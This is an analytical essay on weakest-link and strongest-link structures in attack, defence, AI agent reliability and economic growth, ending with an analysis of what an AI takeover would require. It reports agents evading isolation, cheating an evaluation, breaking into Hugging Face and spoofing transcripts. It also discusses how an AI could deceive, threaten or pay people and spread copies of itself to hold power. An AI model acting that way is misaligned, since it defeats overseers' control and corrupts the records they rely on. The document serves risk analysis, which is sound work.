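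In this version, the attacker has the advantage of needing only one success, but it may still decide that an attack is not worthwhile. With four fronts and the same prizes of 200 and 40, it does not attack in one case out of five. Arce and colleagues likewise find that a terrorist group may launch no attack even when it can choose between conventional weapons and more destructive suicide attacks.

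### How people played the game

*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) tested both versions on 96 students at Purdue University. Each student played 40 rounds, half as attacker and half as defender, against a new random opponent each round. There were four targets. Winning was worth 200 tokens to the defender and either 40 or 80 to the attacker, and players did not get back the tokens they spent. The students earned about $25 on average.

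| Rule for winning a target | Attacker's prize | Attacker struck at most one target | Attacker struck all four | Defender guarded all four | Attacker won (prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance equals share of effort | 40 | 54% | 24% | 92% | 51% (52%) |
| Chance equals share of effort | 80 | 51% | 32% | 84% | 68% (74%) |
| Greater effort always wins | 40 | 89% | 6% | 87% | 33% (40%) |
| Greater effort always wins | 80 | 81% | 12% | 62% | 68% (69%) |

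When the side that put more effort into a target always won it, attackers mostly attacked at most one target, as the theory predicts. When the chance of winning depended on each side's share of the effort, the theory predicts that attackers will always attack all four targets, but more than half the time they attacked at most one. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally focus on a single target because they need only one success.

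An abstract of an earlier version of *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* gives the share of single-target attacks as more than 80 percent when greater effort always won, and almost 45 percent when each side's share of effort set its odds of winning. This comparison appears to exaggerate the difference. In the final data, the figures above 80 percent include rounds in which the attacker struck nothing, while the figure near 45 percent does not. Attackers struck exactly one target in 61 and 70 percent of rounds under the first rule, and in 44 and 46 percent under the second.

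Concentrating on one target seems to have reduced attackers' earnings only slightly. Among those who did not overspend wildly, attackers who struck one target earned less than those who struck all four (3.8 tokens against 6.7 with the smaller prize, and 23 against 29 with the larger), but the gap almost disappears when the overspenders are included. Under the share-of-effort rule, attackers also won nearly as often as the theory predicts, although many used the wrong strategy. An attacker who needs only one success can apparently do well despite playing imperfectly, at least against a student defender with the same information and experience.

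### The kill chain

A well-known approach to computer security seems to contradict all this. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, argue that intruders have no inherent advantage. They worked at Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer that foreign spies often try to hack, and they divided an intrusion into seven stages called a "kill chain":

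1. Research the target.
2. Build a malicious file.
3. Deliver it, for example by email.
4. Use a software flaw or a careless user to run the intruder's code.
5. Install a back door.
6. Open a channel for controlling the computer from outside.
7. Do what the intruder came to do, such as copying secret files.

The intruder has to complete every stage, so the defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them. Intruders also tend to reuse tools, because building new ones for every attempt is expensive, so the defender can learn from each failed attempt how to recognise the next.

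Lockheed's security team saw this happen in March 2009. On March 3 it caught an email with an attachment that exploited a known but unpatched flaw in Adobe's PDF software. A similar email came from the same address the next day. The third attempt, on March 23, had a different sender, a subject line about celebrities without make-up instead of missile defence, and an exploit for a PowerPoint flaw that neither Microsoft nor Lockheed knew about. The team still blocked it because they recognised the internet address it was sent through, which matched the second email's, and the back door it contained, which matched the one in both earlier emails.

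This is good evidence that a single powerful new tool may not be enough for an intruder. We can't infer much from it about how often intruders fail, because the team chose the example from attempts it had caught. Hutchins and colleagues also limit their claim to cases where defenders add countermeasures faster than intruders change their methods.

That condition has a large effect. Suppose the defender has a 30 percent chance of stopping an intruder at each of the seven stages. One attempt then succeeds with probability 0.7⁷, or about 8 percent. If the defender learns nothing, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 82 percent. If every failed attempt halves the next one's chance, the overall chance of a success never exceeds 16 percent, however many attempts the intruder makes.

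### Breaking something and holding it

An intruder must complete every stage of a kill chain to reach one target, whereas the attacker in Clark and Konrad's game has several possible targets and needs to win only one. Both models apply to an attack on a company with a thousand computers, because each computer is a separate front with its own kill chain. The company's defenders can stop any one intrusion by blocking a single stage, but they have to stop every intrusion.

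The overall advantage therefore depends on the attacker's goal. Kovenock and Roberson's model also covers networks in which the attacker has to win every target. With four targets, a prize of 200 for the defender and 40 for the attacker, and the greater effort always winning, their formulas give an attacker who needs any one target a 40 percent chance of success. An attacker who needs all four succeeds only 2.5 percent of the time and doesn't try 95 percent of the time. The defender can protect only one target, chosen at random, and the attacker has to overcome that defence without knowing where it is.

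An agent that only wants to break something usually needs only one way to succeed. It can black out a city by destroying one vital part of the electricity grid. Running the grid against the wishes of the people who maintain it is much harder, because the power stations and lines all have to keep working and repairs have to continue. An AI that had seized power might be in the defender's position in Clark and Konrad's game, having to hold many things while people needed only one way to take back control.

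The roles do not always reverse like this. Breaking things could be a way for an AI to hold power if it killed or disabled everyone able to resist and could manage without them. It could also threaten to break one thing to make people hand over others. And if it had copies of itself on thousands of computers, people trying to shut it down would have to find every copy, so they would again have the weakest-link task. How much an AI would have to hold depends on what a takeover physically requires.

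Someone who says that "attackers need to succeed only once" is therefore also making a claim about the attackers' goal. The phrase fits sabotage and theft, but anyone who applies it to gaining lasting power over humanity needs to argue that one success would secure everything else.

### When a bottleneck survives

Five conditions can keep a bottleneck in place against an able agent that is trying to get around it.

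An adversary may have no way around an obstacle. This is the unavoidable-condition test again, and the answer often depends on how broadly someone describes the obstacle. "The AI must own a robot factory" is easy to get around, because the AI could hire people, trick them or take over somebody else's factory. "The AI must get physical work done somehow" is much closer to unavoidable, but there are also many more ways to meet it. People can go wrong by showing that the broad condition is unavoidable and then using the low probability of the narrow one.

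Failure may set an adversary back or expose it. In the three-step plan, if each failure has an even chance of ending the attempt, the probability of success falls from 44 to 9 percent. Failure is riskier with some obstacles than with others. An AI could test millions of passwords against a stolen file without anyone knowing, but it could not secretly test a bioweapon on a town. Monitoring can therefore protect people even if it blocks nothing directly, as long as someone acts on what it reveals.

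The defender may also adapt. Lockheed's team made repeated attacks harder by learning from each attempt. Defenders can also make their defences hard to predict before an attack begins. Arce and colleagues point out that many models let the attacker see the defences before choosing a target, although defenders can often hide them or change them at random. An agent that does not know which route is weakest benefits less from having a choice. This protection is weaker if the agent learns faster than the defender, or if the defenders rely on AI systems that share the agent's flaws.

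An adversary cannot go around a physical limit, however clever it is. Nobody can send a signal faster than light or run a factory without energy. But many limits that people call physical only describe present methods. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that data centres today use far more electricity than intelligent work requires. The need for laboratory experiments, one of titotal's obstacles, is also not a hard limit, because the AI might find a good enough way to simulate molecules, or a plan that does not involve new ones.

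Finally, the agent may have too little time. Suppose each attempt at one of the three steps takes a month, failures are harmless and there is always another way to try. The agent then has a 26 percent chance of finishing within six months, 75 percent within a year and 99 percent within two years. The obstacle would seriously hinder an AI that expects its developers to replace it in six months, but would hardly affect one that can wait. Delay protects people only if something else happens in the meantime, such as their defences improving.

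An AI might save time by running many copies of itself and trying several ways around an obstacle at once. But its failures would also come faster, and if people could see them, someone would respond sooner.

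## How AI agents perform on long tasks and behind barriers

An AI agent that has to do a hundred things in a row can fail at any of them, whether it is closing a company's accounts or trying to get past its developers' security. One well-known argument was that this makes long tasks hopeless for today's kind of AI. If that were right, rapid economic gains and an AI takeover would both require a different kind of AI.

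### The compounding-error argument

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose each token has the same small probability, e, of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who then worked at Meta, concluded in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) that such models "are doomed" and that fixing the problem would require a major redesign. The formula is a stage decomposition in which every token is a stage, so even tiny error rates matter. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that if e, the error rate per token, is 1 percent, the chance of a correct answer falls to half after about 70 tokens. At 0.1 percent it takes about 700 tokens,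 which is still only a page or two.

The algebra is right, but it assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

The assumption about recovery matters most. Take a task of 1,000 steps in which the agent makes a mistake on 1 percent of them.

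| Share of mistakes the agent repairs | Chance of finishing with no mistake left |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |

The agent in the last row is just as careless as the one in the first, but it checks its work.

If the agent can also find old mistakes, its chance of success need not fall towards zero. Miranda suggests modelling an agent as either on track or off track. Suppose at each step an agent on track has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, and an agent off track has a 20 percent chance of getting back. Over a long task, it will be on track about 95 percent of the time, whether the task takes a thousand steps or a million (0.2/(0.2 + 0.01) ≈ 0.95).

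LeCun's formula still applies to mistakes that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending money to a thief. If one mistake in 100 is of this kind, the agent has a 50% chance of making one within roughly 7,000 steps.

LeCun could reply that an answer with a repaired mistake never left the set of correct answers. The formula would then hold, but e would be the rate of fatal mistakes, which may be far lower than the rate of all mistakes. We could no longer tell from the formula alone whether long tasks are hopeless.

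In practice, models can now find and fix many of their own errors, especially when a computer can check the work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI's formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One wrong step can invalidate a proof, so long proofs should be among the hardest tasks for a model whose errors compound. But a proof checker rejects a bad step, and the model can then try another.

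### Following simple instructions for a long time

The same arithmetic can support optimism. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the longest task it can finish with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99 percent accuracy per step, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent, one of 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, lets the model finish tasks ten times as long.

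Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived this formula and then tested how models behave. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure had to come from carrying out the instructions badly.

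Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant error rate.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When the history contained no errors, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the models made next, and making them bigger did not help.

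This finding matters mainly for tasks in which the agent can go back and fix its mistakes. An agent that becomes more careless after each mistake is much less likely to complete such a task. If a task allows no errors, the first one already causes failure, so later errors don't change the outcome.

Models that reason before answering did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of additions that each model could do at once with at least 80 percent accuracy:

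| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| Large models that did not reason first | 6 or fewer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

If its errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, GPT-5 would have made about one per 10,000 steps. The models in the table are from 2025, so it shows how quickly the old objection weakened rather than what AI can do now. Adding up numbers is also much simpler than real work, in which an agent has many possible actions and often more than one good plan.

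### Time horizons

METR measures a task's length differently, by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the AI will succeed half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR found that it had been doubling every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

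The 27-hour figure measures difficulty, not how long an AI can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to the task, as a freelance contractor would be, so someone who already knew the project might need much less than 27 hours.

Long time horizons are hard to measure precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted in March that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were hard enough to test the model. METR added much longer tasks for the November results.

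A 50 percent success threshold also doesn't show how long a task an agent can do reliably, which matters when failure would do serious damage. Few companies would give a week's work to a contractor who failed half the time. Estimating horizons for higher success rates requires knowing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task, which fitted METR's early results. An agent would then have a half-life. If it succeeds at one-hour tasks half the time, it succeeds at two-hour tasks a quarter of the time, because it has to get through both hours without failing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, meaning it succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person that long.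 Ord's model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, compared with the 15 minutes METR measured.

The result suggested that long tasks have a weakest-link structure and that the agents of the time were bad at recovering from mistakes. People appeared to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed 6 percent of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent.

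In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. According to Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, an analysis by Gus Hamilton had found a better fit with one extra number, k. If T is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

0.5^((t/T)^k).

This is the half-life model when k = 1. Hamilton found that k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A value below 1 means the success rate falls steeply at first and then more slowly as tasks get longer, so an agent does better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than its horizon and worse on shorter ones.

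The table applies both versions to a horizon of 27 hours. The results are illustrations, not METR's measurements, because nobody has shown that the newest models follow either curve.

| Required chance of success | Longest task with a constant failure rate (k = 1) | Longest task with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
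| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Ord considers this horizon deeply uncertain. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's but gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long. So anyone who quotes the 27 hours as evidence that AI can do a job reliably is relying on a number that hardly anyone has measured.

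### What happens inside a long task

Hamilton's result could come from mixing easy tasks with hard ones just as easily as from agents failing less as they go on. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the rest. Its overall success rate falls to 47 percent at ten hours, but only to 44 percent at 20. The decline slows because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by the tenth hour, even though the agent's failure rate on each task stays constant.

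Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of the kind METR or Hamilton fitted can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeated attempts provide more information. If each task had its own constant failure rate, succeeding four times in a row at a one-hour task would be as likely as succeeding once at a similar four-hour task. The horizon for four successes in a row should then be four times shorter than the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Succeeding at a task four times in a row therefore seems to be easier than succeeding once at a task four times as long.

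One possible reason is that the early steps of a long task are harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this by giving two openly available models the same problem at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same at both lengths. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read.

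A forecaster can't predict an agent's success on a long task by multiplying its accuracy on short ones, because the agent's accuracy on each step can change with the length of the task.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as difficult for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

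The horizons may be much shorter in ordinary work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software tasks with clear rules for success, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the horizons for this internal work were 33 and 41 times shorter than METR-based estimates for the same models. Those estimates were extrapolated from other benchmark scores, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a gap this large is hard to explain by extrapolation error alone.

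### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent's score on repeated attempts at a task can depend heavily on whether researchers count a success when at least one attempt works or only when all of them do. If an agent has a 0.7 chance of success on each of five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 percent, and the chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent.

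Many economic uses of AI require consistent performance. A firm that uses AI to run its payroll, for example, needs it to pay everyone correctly every time. But some attacks need only one success, as when a criminal tries to break into a thousand companies and gets into one. This difference is one plausible reason to expect harm from AI before large economic gains.

But the two figures hold only if attempts are independent, and real attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 1.5 and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table compares this with independent attempts, assuming that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks.

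| Pattern of attempts | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Like GPT-5 in METR's tests | 50% | 66% | 34% |

Whether a task suits the agent affects all five attempts, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Retrying therefore helps an attacker much less, and a business gets much more consistent results, than if the attempts were independent. Zhao reports that across all of METR's data, 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60 percent expected from independent runs.

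The division between business and attack also no longer holds when somebody can check the results. A programmer can run five versions of a program through a set of tests and keep one that passes. Checking turns each step into a strongest-link problem, because only one attempt has to succeed, even though the project still needs every step. Suppose a project has 20 steps and an agent has a 70 percent chance of completing each one. With one attempt per step, the whole project succeeds 0.08 percent of the time. With five independent attempts per step and a reliable test to pick out the good ones, it succeeds 95 percent of the time.

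Work that is hard to check benefits far less from many attempts. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company could ask for a hundred such designs, but an expert would have to read them all, and the expert's time would become the bottleneck.

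Attackers, for their part, need consistency when they have to stay hidden for months or hold on to what they have taken.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, built a test to distinguish succeeding once from succeeding every time. It has 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, 136 in all, and those within a group differ only in details such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

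The scores below are for three of the models. The last column is the estimated chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each question in a group four times.

| Model | One try at one question | At least one right in 16 | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

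The five best models scored between 96 and 98 percent on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when all 16 tries had to be right. As in Kremer's model of production, multiplication turned small differences in skill into large ones. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by less than 7 points on a single try and by 29 points when all 16 had to be right.

The errors were again far from independent. At 97.8 percent accuracy per answer, 16 independent answers would all be right only 70 percent of the time, but GPT-6.2 Astra's were all right 92.4 percent of the time. It tended to fail the same few questions every time, so four tries at a question raised its chance of at least one correct answer only from 97.8 to 97.9 percent.

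Changing the question made more difference. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its group, and most groups with any failures had failures on only one of their four questions. A user who gets a wrong answer may therefore do better to rephrase the question than to repeat it. The same could be true of an agent that can vary its approach to an obstacle, although the exam didn't test that.

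About three quarters of the wrong answers were visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position. More reasoning did little to reduce these mistakes. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high effort, its consistency score rose from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision questions. An agent that works with text may be much more dependable than one that has to navigate a building.

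The 86 percent figure has two limitations. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so models are presumably more reliable on ordinary easy questions. They also didn't measure human consistency. Four people each answered one question from every group, once, and were right 91 percent of the time. Someone with an independent 91 percent chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right only about a fifth of the time. People's errors are probably not independent either, but the exam doesn't establish that people are more reliable than the best models.

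### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done between July 7 and 13.

Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other were using an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the evaluation, then worked together for days to get the results accepted. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

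At first the agents seemed to be trying to steal the solutions to the benchmark, according to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. In either case, the agents had a narrow goal, and something useful for it was behind a barrier. Neither motive involves hostility to people or a wish for power.

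The incident is good evidence that current agents can get around barriers that their developers expected to hold, without anyone telling them to. It also shows what can happen when isolation fails. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past some obstacle. The chance that at least one succeeds is 70 percent. If the agents are isolated, usually only one or two get through. If they can share what they learn, all 1,200 can get through, so what the group can do depends on its best agent.

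The investigators also found that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. The spoofing may be as worrying as the break-in, because monitoring protects people only if the records are accurate.

It is much weaker evidence about takeover. The agents were taking a hacking test, and computer security is the kind of obstacle they should be best at getting around. They had to break in, but they didn't have to keep control of anything while people tried to remove them, and they didn't need factories, money or human helpers.

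We also can't calculate from this incident how often barriers fail. The 1,200 agents worked together, so they are closer to one attempt than to 1,200. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, so this one was not isolated, but a list of incidents leaves out the attempts that barriers stopped.

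## What growth, damage and takeover each require

OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face, but breaking into a company takes far fewer skills than running one. Jones's claim that weak links slow the benefits of AI and may speed up its risks depends on this kind of gap. Written out in full, the argument in the abstract by Jones needs six premises:

1. Most production requires many tasks, and plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.
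2. AI becomes very good at some tasks long before it can do all of them.
3. Large gains in output therefore have to wait until machines can do nearly everything.
4. Damaging one essential task can cost far more than improving it would add.
5. A skill that AI acquires early, such as software engineering, is enough to do that damage.
6. Somebody who wants to do it can use the AI, and defenders do not stop them in time.

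The first three premises make up the forecast of slow growth. The fourth follows from the formula used to calculate the value of free software. The table shows how total output changes when the economy gains or loses software, which makes up 2 percent of GDP.

| Change in software | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited software | +0.9% | +2% |
| Half of it lost | −3% | −2% |
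| 90% lost | −51% | −15% |
| 99% lost | −95% | −66% |

At Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, losing 90 percent of software would do more than 50 times as much harm as unlimited software would do good. But these losses are calculated for a whole type of task failing everywhere. A hacker who shuts down one bank does much less damage, because customers can use other banks. The loss also depends on how long the failure lasts. If output fell by 51 percent for a week and then recovered, the year's output would be only about 1 percent lower.

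The real weak links are therefore tasks that people can't do elsewhere or restore quickly. Jones's examples are supply chains during the Covid pandemic and the machines from the Dutch company ASML that chipmakers need to make the most advanced chips.

Premise 6 is the least secure, because defenders can use AI too. It also affects how reassuring slow growth is. In its summary of Jones and Tonetti's February talk, Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) suggests that weak links could delay explosive growth by 75 years, which may give humanity time to deal with AI's existential risks. The delay would give people that time for risks that arrive along with growth, but they would not have the full 75 years to prepare for a risk that requires only one skill AI acquires early.

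### A broken signature scheme and a new drug

Two events of 2026 seem to fit Jones's claim well. An AI found a serious weakness in a security system within days, and a drug discovered with AI began a trial that will take years.

The security system was HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Its designers wanted it to resist future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model then found a way to halve the effective length of HAWK's keys in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

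Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

The drug is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine is developing for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Conversable Economist points out that longer and healthier lives might matter more to people than AI's effect on GDP, so medicine is a useful test of Jones's claim. At the end of 2019, Insilico identified the protein the drug acts on. It had a candidate drug ready for further testing after roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that it had given the drug to the first patient in the Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval.

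Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that AI greatly speeds up the search for a drug candidate, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). The company plans to treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each, enrol the last of them by November 2028, have initial results by December 2029 and win approval by September 2030.

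If all goes well, the drug will have taken almost 11 years from target to approval, with about 14 percent of that time spent searching for a candidate. An AI that did the search instantly would have brought approval forward only to early 2029. More than two of the four remaining years are for finding patients, which might go faster with more hospitals, but watching each patient would still take a year.

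HAWK's 60 hours cover only the discovery, so they are better compared with the 18 months than with rentosertib's 11 years. The two cases differ most in what has to happen next. A criminal who finds a flaw in a system already in use may be able to exploit it the same day. A drug company has to show that its discovery is safe and works, and then get permission to sell it. Somebody who wanted to poison people would not need to run a trial. Much of the delay therefore comes from the need for reliability and permission, which would exist even if production had no weak links.

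Attackers can also check their work more easily. Anthropic could confirm the attack on HAWK by running it. The same model needed about a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The full attack takes far too much computation to run, so two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

The HAWK attack is weaker evidence of danger than the 60 hours make it seem. The Hacker News' *Claude AI just cracked post quantum* (2026) reports that Anthropic's released code can recover a HAWK-256 key in under four hours on a large server, but HAWK-256 was only a practice target. The estimated number of operations needed to attack HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too many to carry out.

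People had also done much of the work already. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that the proof of HAWK's security was correct but relied on a puzzle that was easier than its designers had estimated.

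Most importantly, nobody was using HAWK yet. Anthropic's discovery kept a weak scheme from becoming a standard, so it was also a quick benefit of AI. The same discovery would have been more dangerous ten years after HAWK became a standard. The obvious repair is to double the key size, which made HAWK uncompetitive as a candidate. In a deployed system, the repair would also have meant updating every device that used HAWK.

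Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders therefore depends partly on how fast people can fix the flaws it finds. Anthropic says that people already struggle to keep up with the software bugs that language models discover. This somewhat supports premise 6 for systems in use.

### Eight billion buttons

Jones's other main worry is biological. In his talk *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), he imagines a future chatbot that can design a lethal virus whose symptoms take three weeks to appear. He says nuclear weapons were manageable because only two groups of people needed watching, whereas such a chatbot would be like giving a red button to each of the world's eight billion people.

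This is a strongest-link structure with a huge number of routes. If each of the world's 8 billion people independently had a one in a billion chance of pressing the button, the chance that at least one would press it would be 99.97 percent.

Someone with a virus design still has to make the virus, find out whether it spreads, and release it. They can skip the permission that Insilico needs, but not the laboratory work. A bad actor who hacks a virology laboratory, as in Jones's example, might avoid some of that work by using the equipment already there. The button comparison is therefore most accurate for attacks that happen entirely on computers. For engineered diseases, its accuracy depends on how much of the laboratory work AI can replace or make easy for a beginner.

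### From damage to lasting power

None of this amounts to a takeover, because killing millions of people does not by itself bring lasting power over the rest.

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on national security, examined the most extreme kind of damage in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. According to The Sociable, it considered whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, one of the report's authors, also wrote about the work for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers concluded that an AI would need all of the following:

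- a goal of causing extinction,
- control over the physical systems that would do the killing, such as weapons or chemical plants,
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing,
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

They considered extinction possible but very hard to cause. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that they saw pandemics as a bigger threat than nuclear war. But a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive.

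Although that is a good reason to doubt extinction, it does little to rule out takeover, since the 800,000 survivors might never regain control of their future. An AI without the goal of extinction might still seek power for some other purpose and attack whoever could take that power away. If it kept people alive to work for it, it would not need to operate without them.

The four conditions are not independent either. It would be easier for an AI that is good at deceiving people to gain control of physical systems, because it could trick people into giving it access. Access also matters in RAND's warning about lesser harm. The Sociable reports RAND as saying that AI could cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed it to, connected it to enough critical systems and let it make decisions. People can refuse to do these things, but the Hugging Face break-in shows that AI agents can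 also gain access that nobody gave them.

To stay in power, an AI would need electricity for its computers and new chips as the old ones failed. It would need factories to make the chips and spare parts, and people or robots to run the factories and repair the power lines. People do nearly all of that physical work today, so human cooperation would meet all of these needs. An AI might get it by paying people, lying to them or threatening them. Many employees already take instructions by email from managers they have never met.

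Dictators rule in much the same way, with little physical strength of their own. The method can fail because soldiers and officials sometimes stop obeying. An AI that depended on people would be in the defender's position in Clark and Konrad's game.

### Could an AI do without supply chains?

Contributors to LessWrong have long disagreed about whether an AI could escape this dependence. Those who doubt it point to the many suppliers a modern factory needs. An AI that killed everyone would soon run out of spare parts, and it would face the weak link that Jones mentions, since chipmakers need ASML's machines and ASML needs its own suppliers. On this view, a sensible AI would not attack until robots could do every job in the supply chain.

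The opposing argument is that an AI would need only a small part of the economy. It would not need farms, schools or concerts. Supply chains are long partly because companies compete on price and quality, whereas an AI that only needed to survive could use slow, expensive methods and older kinds of chips. It could rely on what people left behind while it built simpler supply chains.

If 10 percent of an AI's chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would lose half of them in a little under seven years. If it started with 10,000 robots that could double their number every year, it would have about 10 million after ten years, which might be enough to build a new industry. But the robots would have to make every part of themselves. If they could make everything except one sensor, the supply of that sensor would limit their number.

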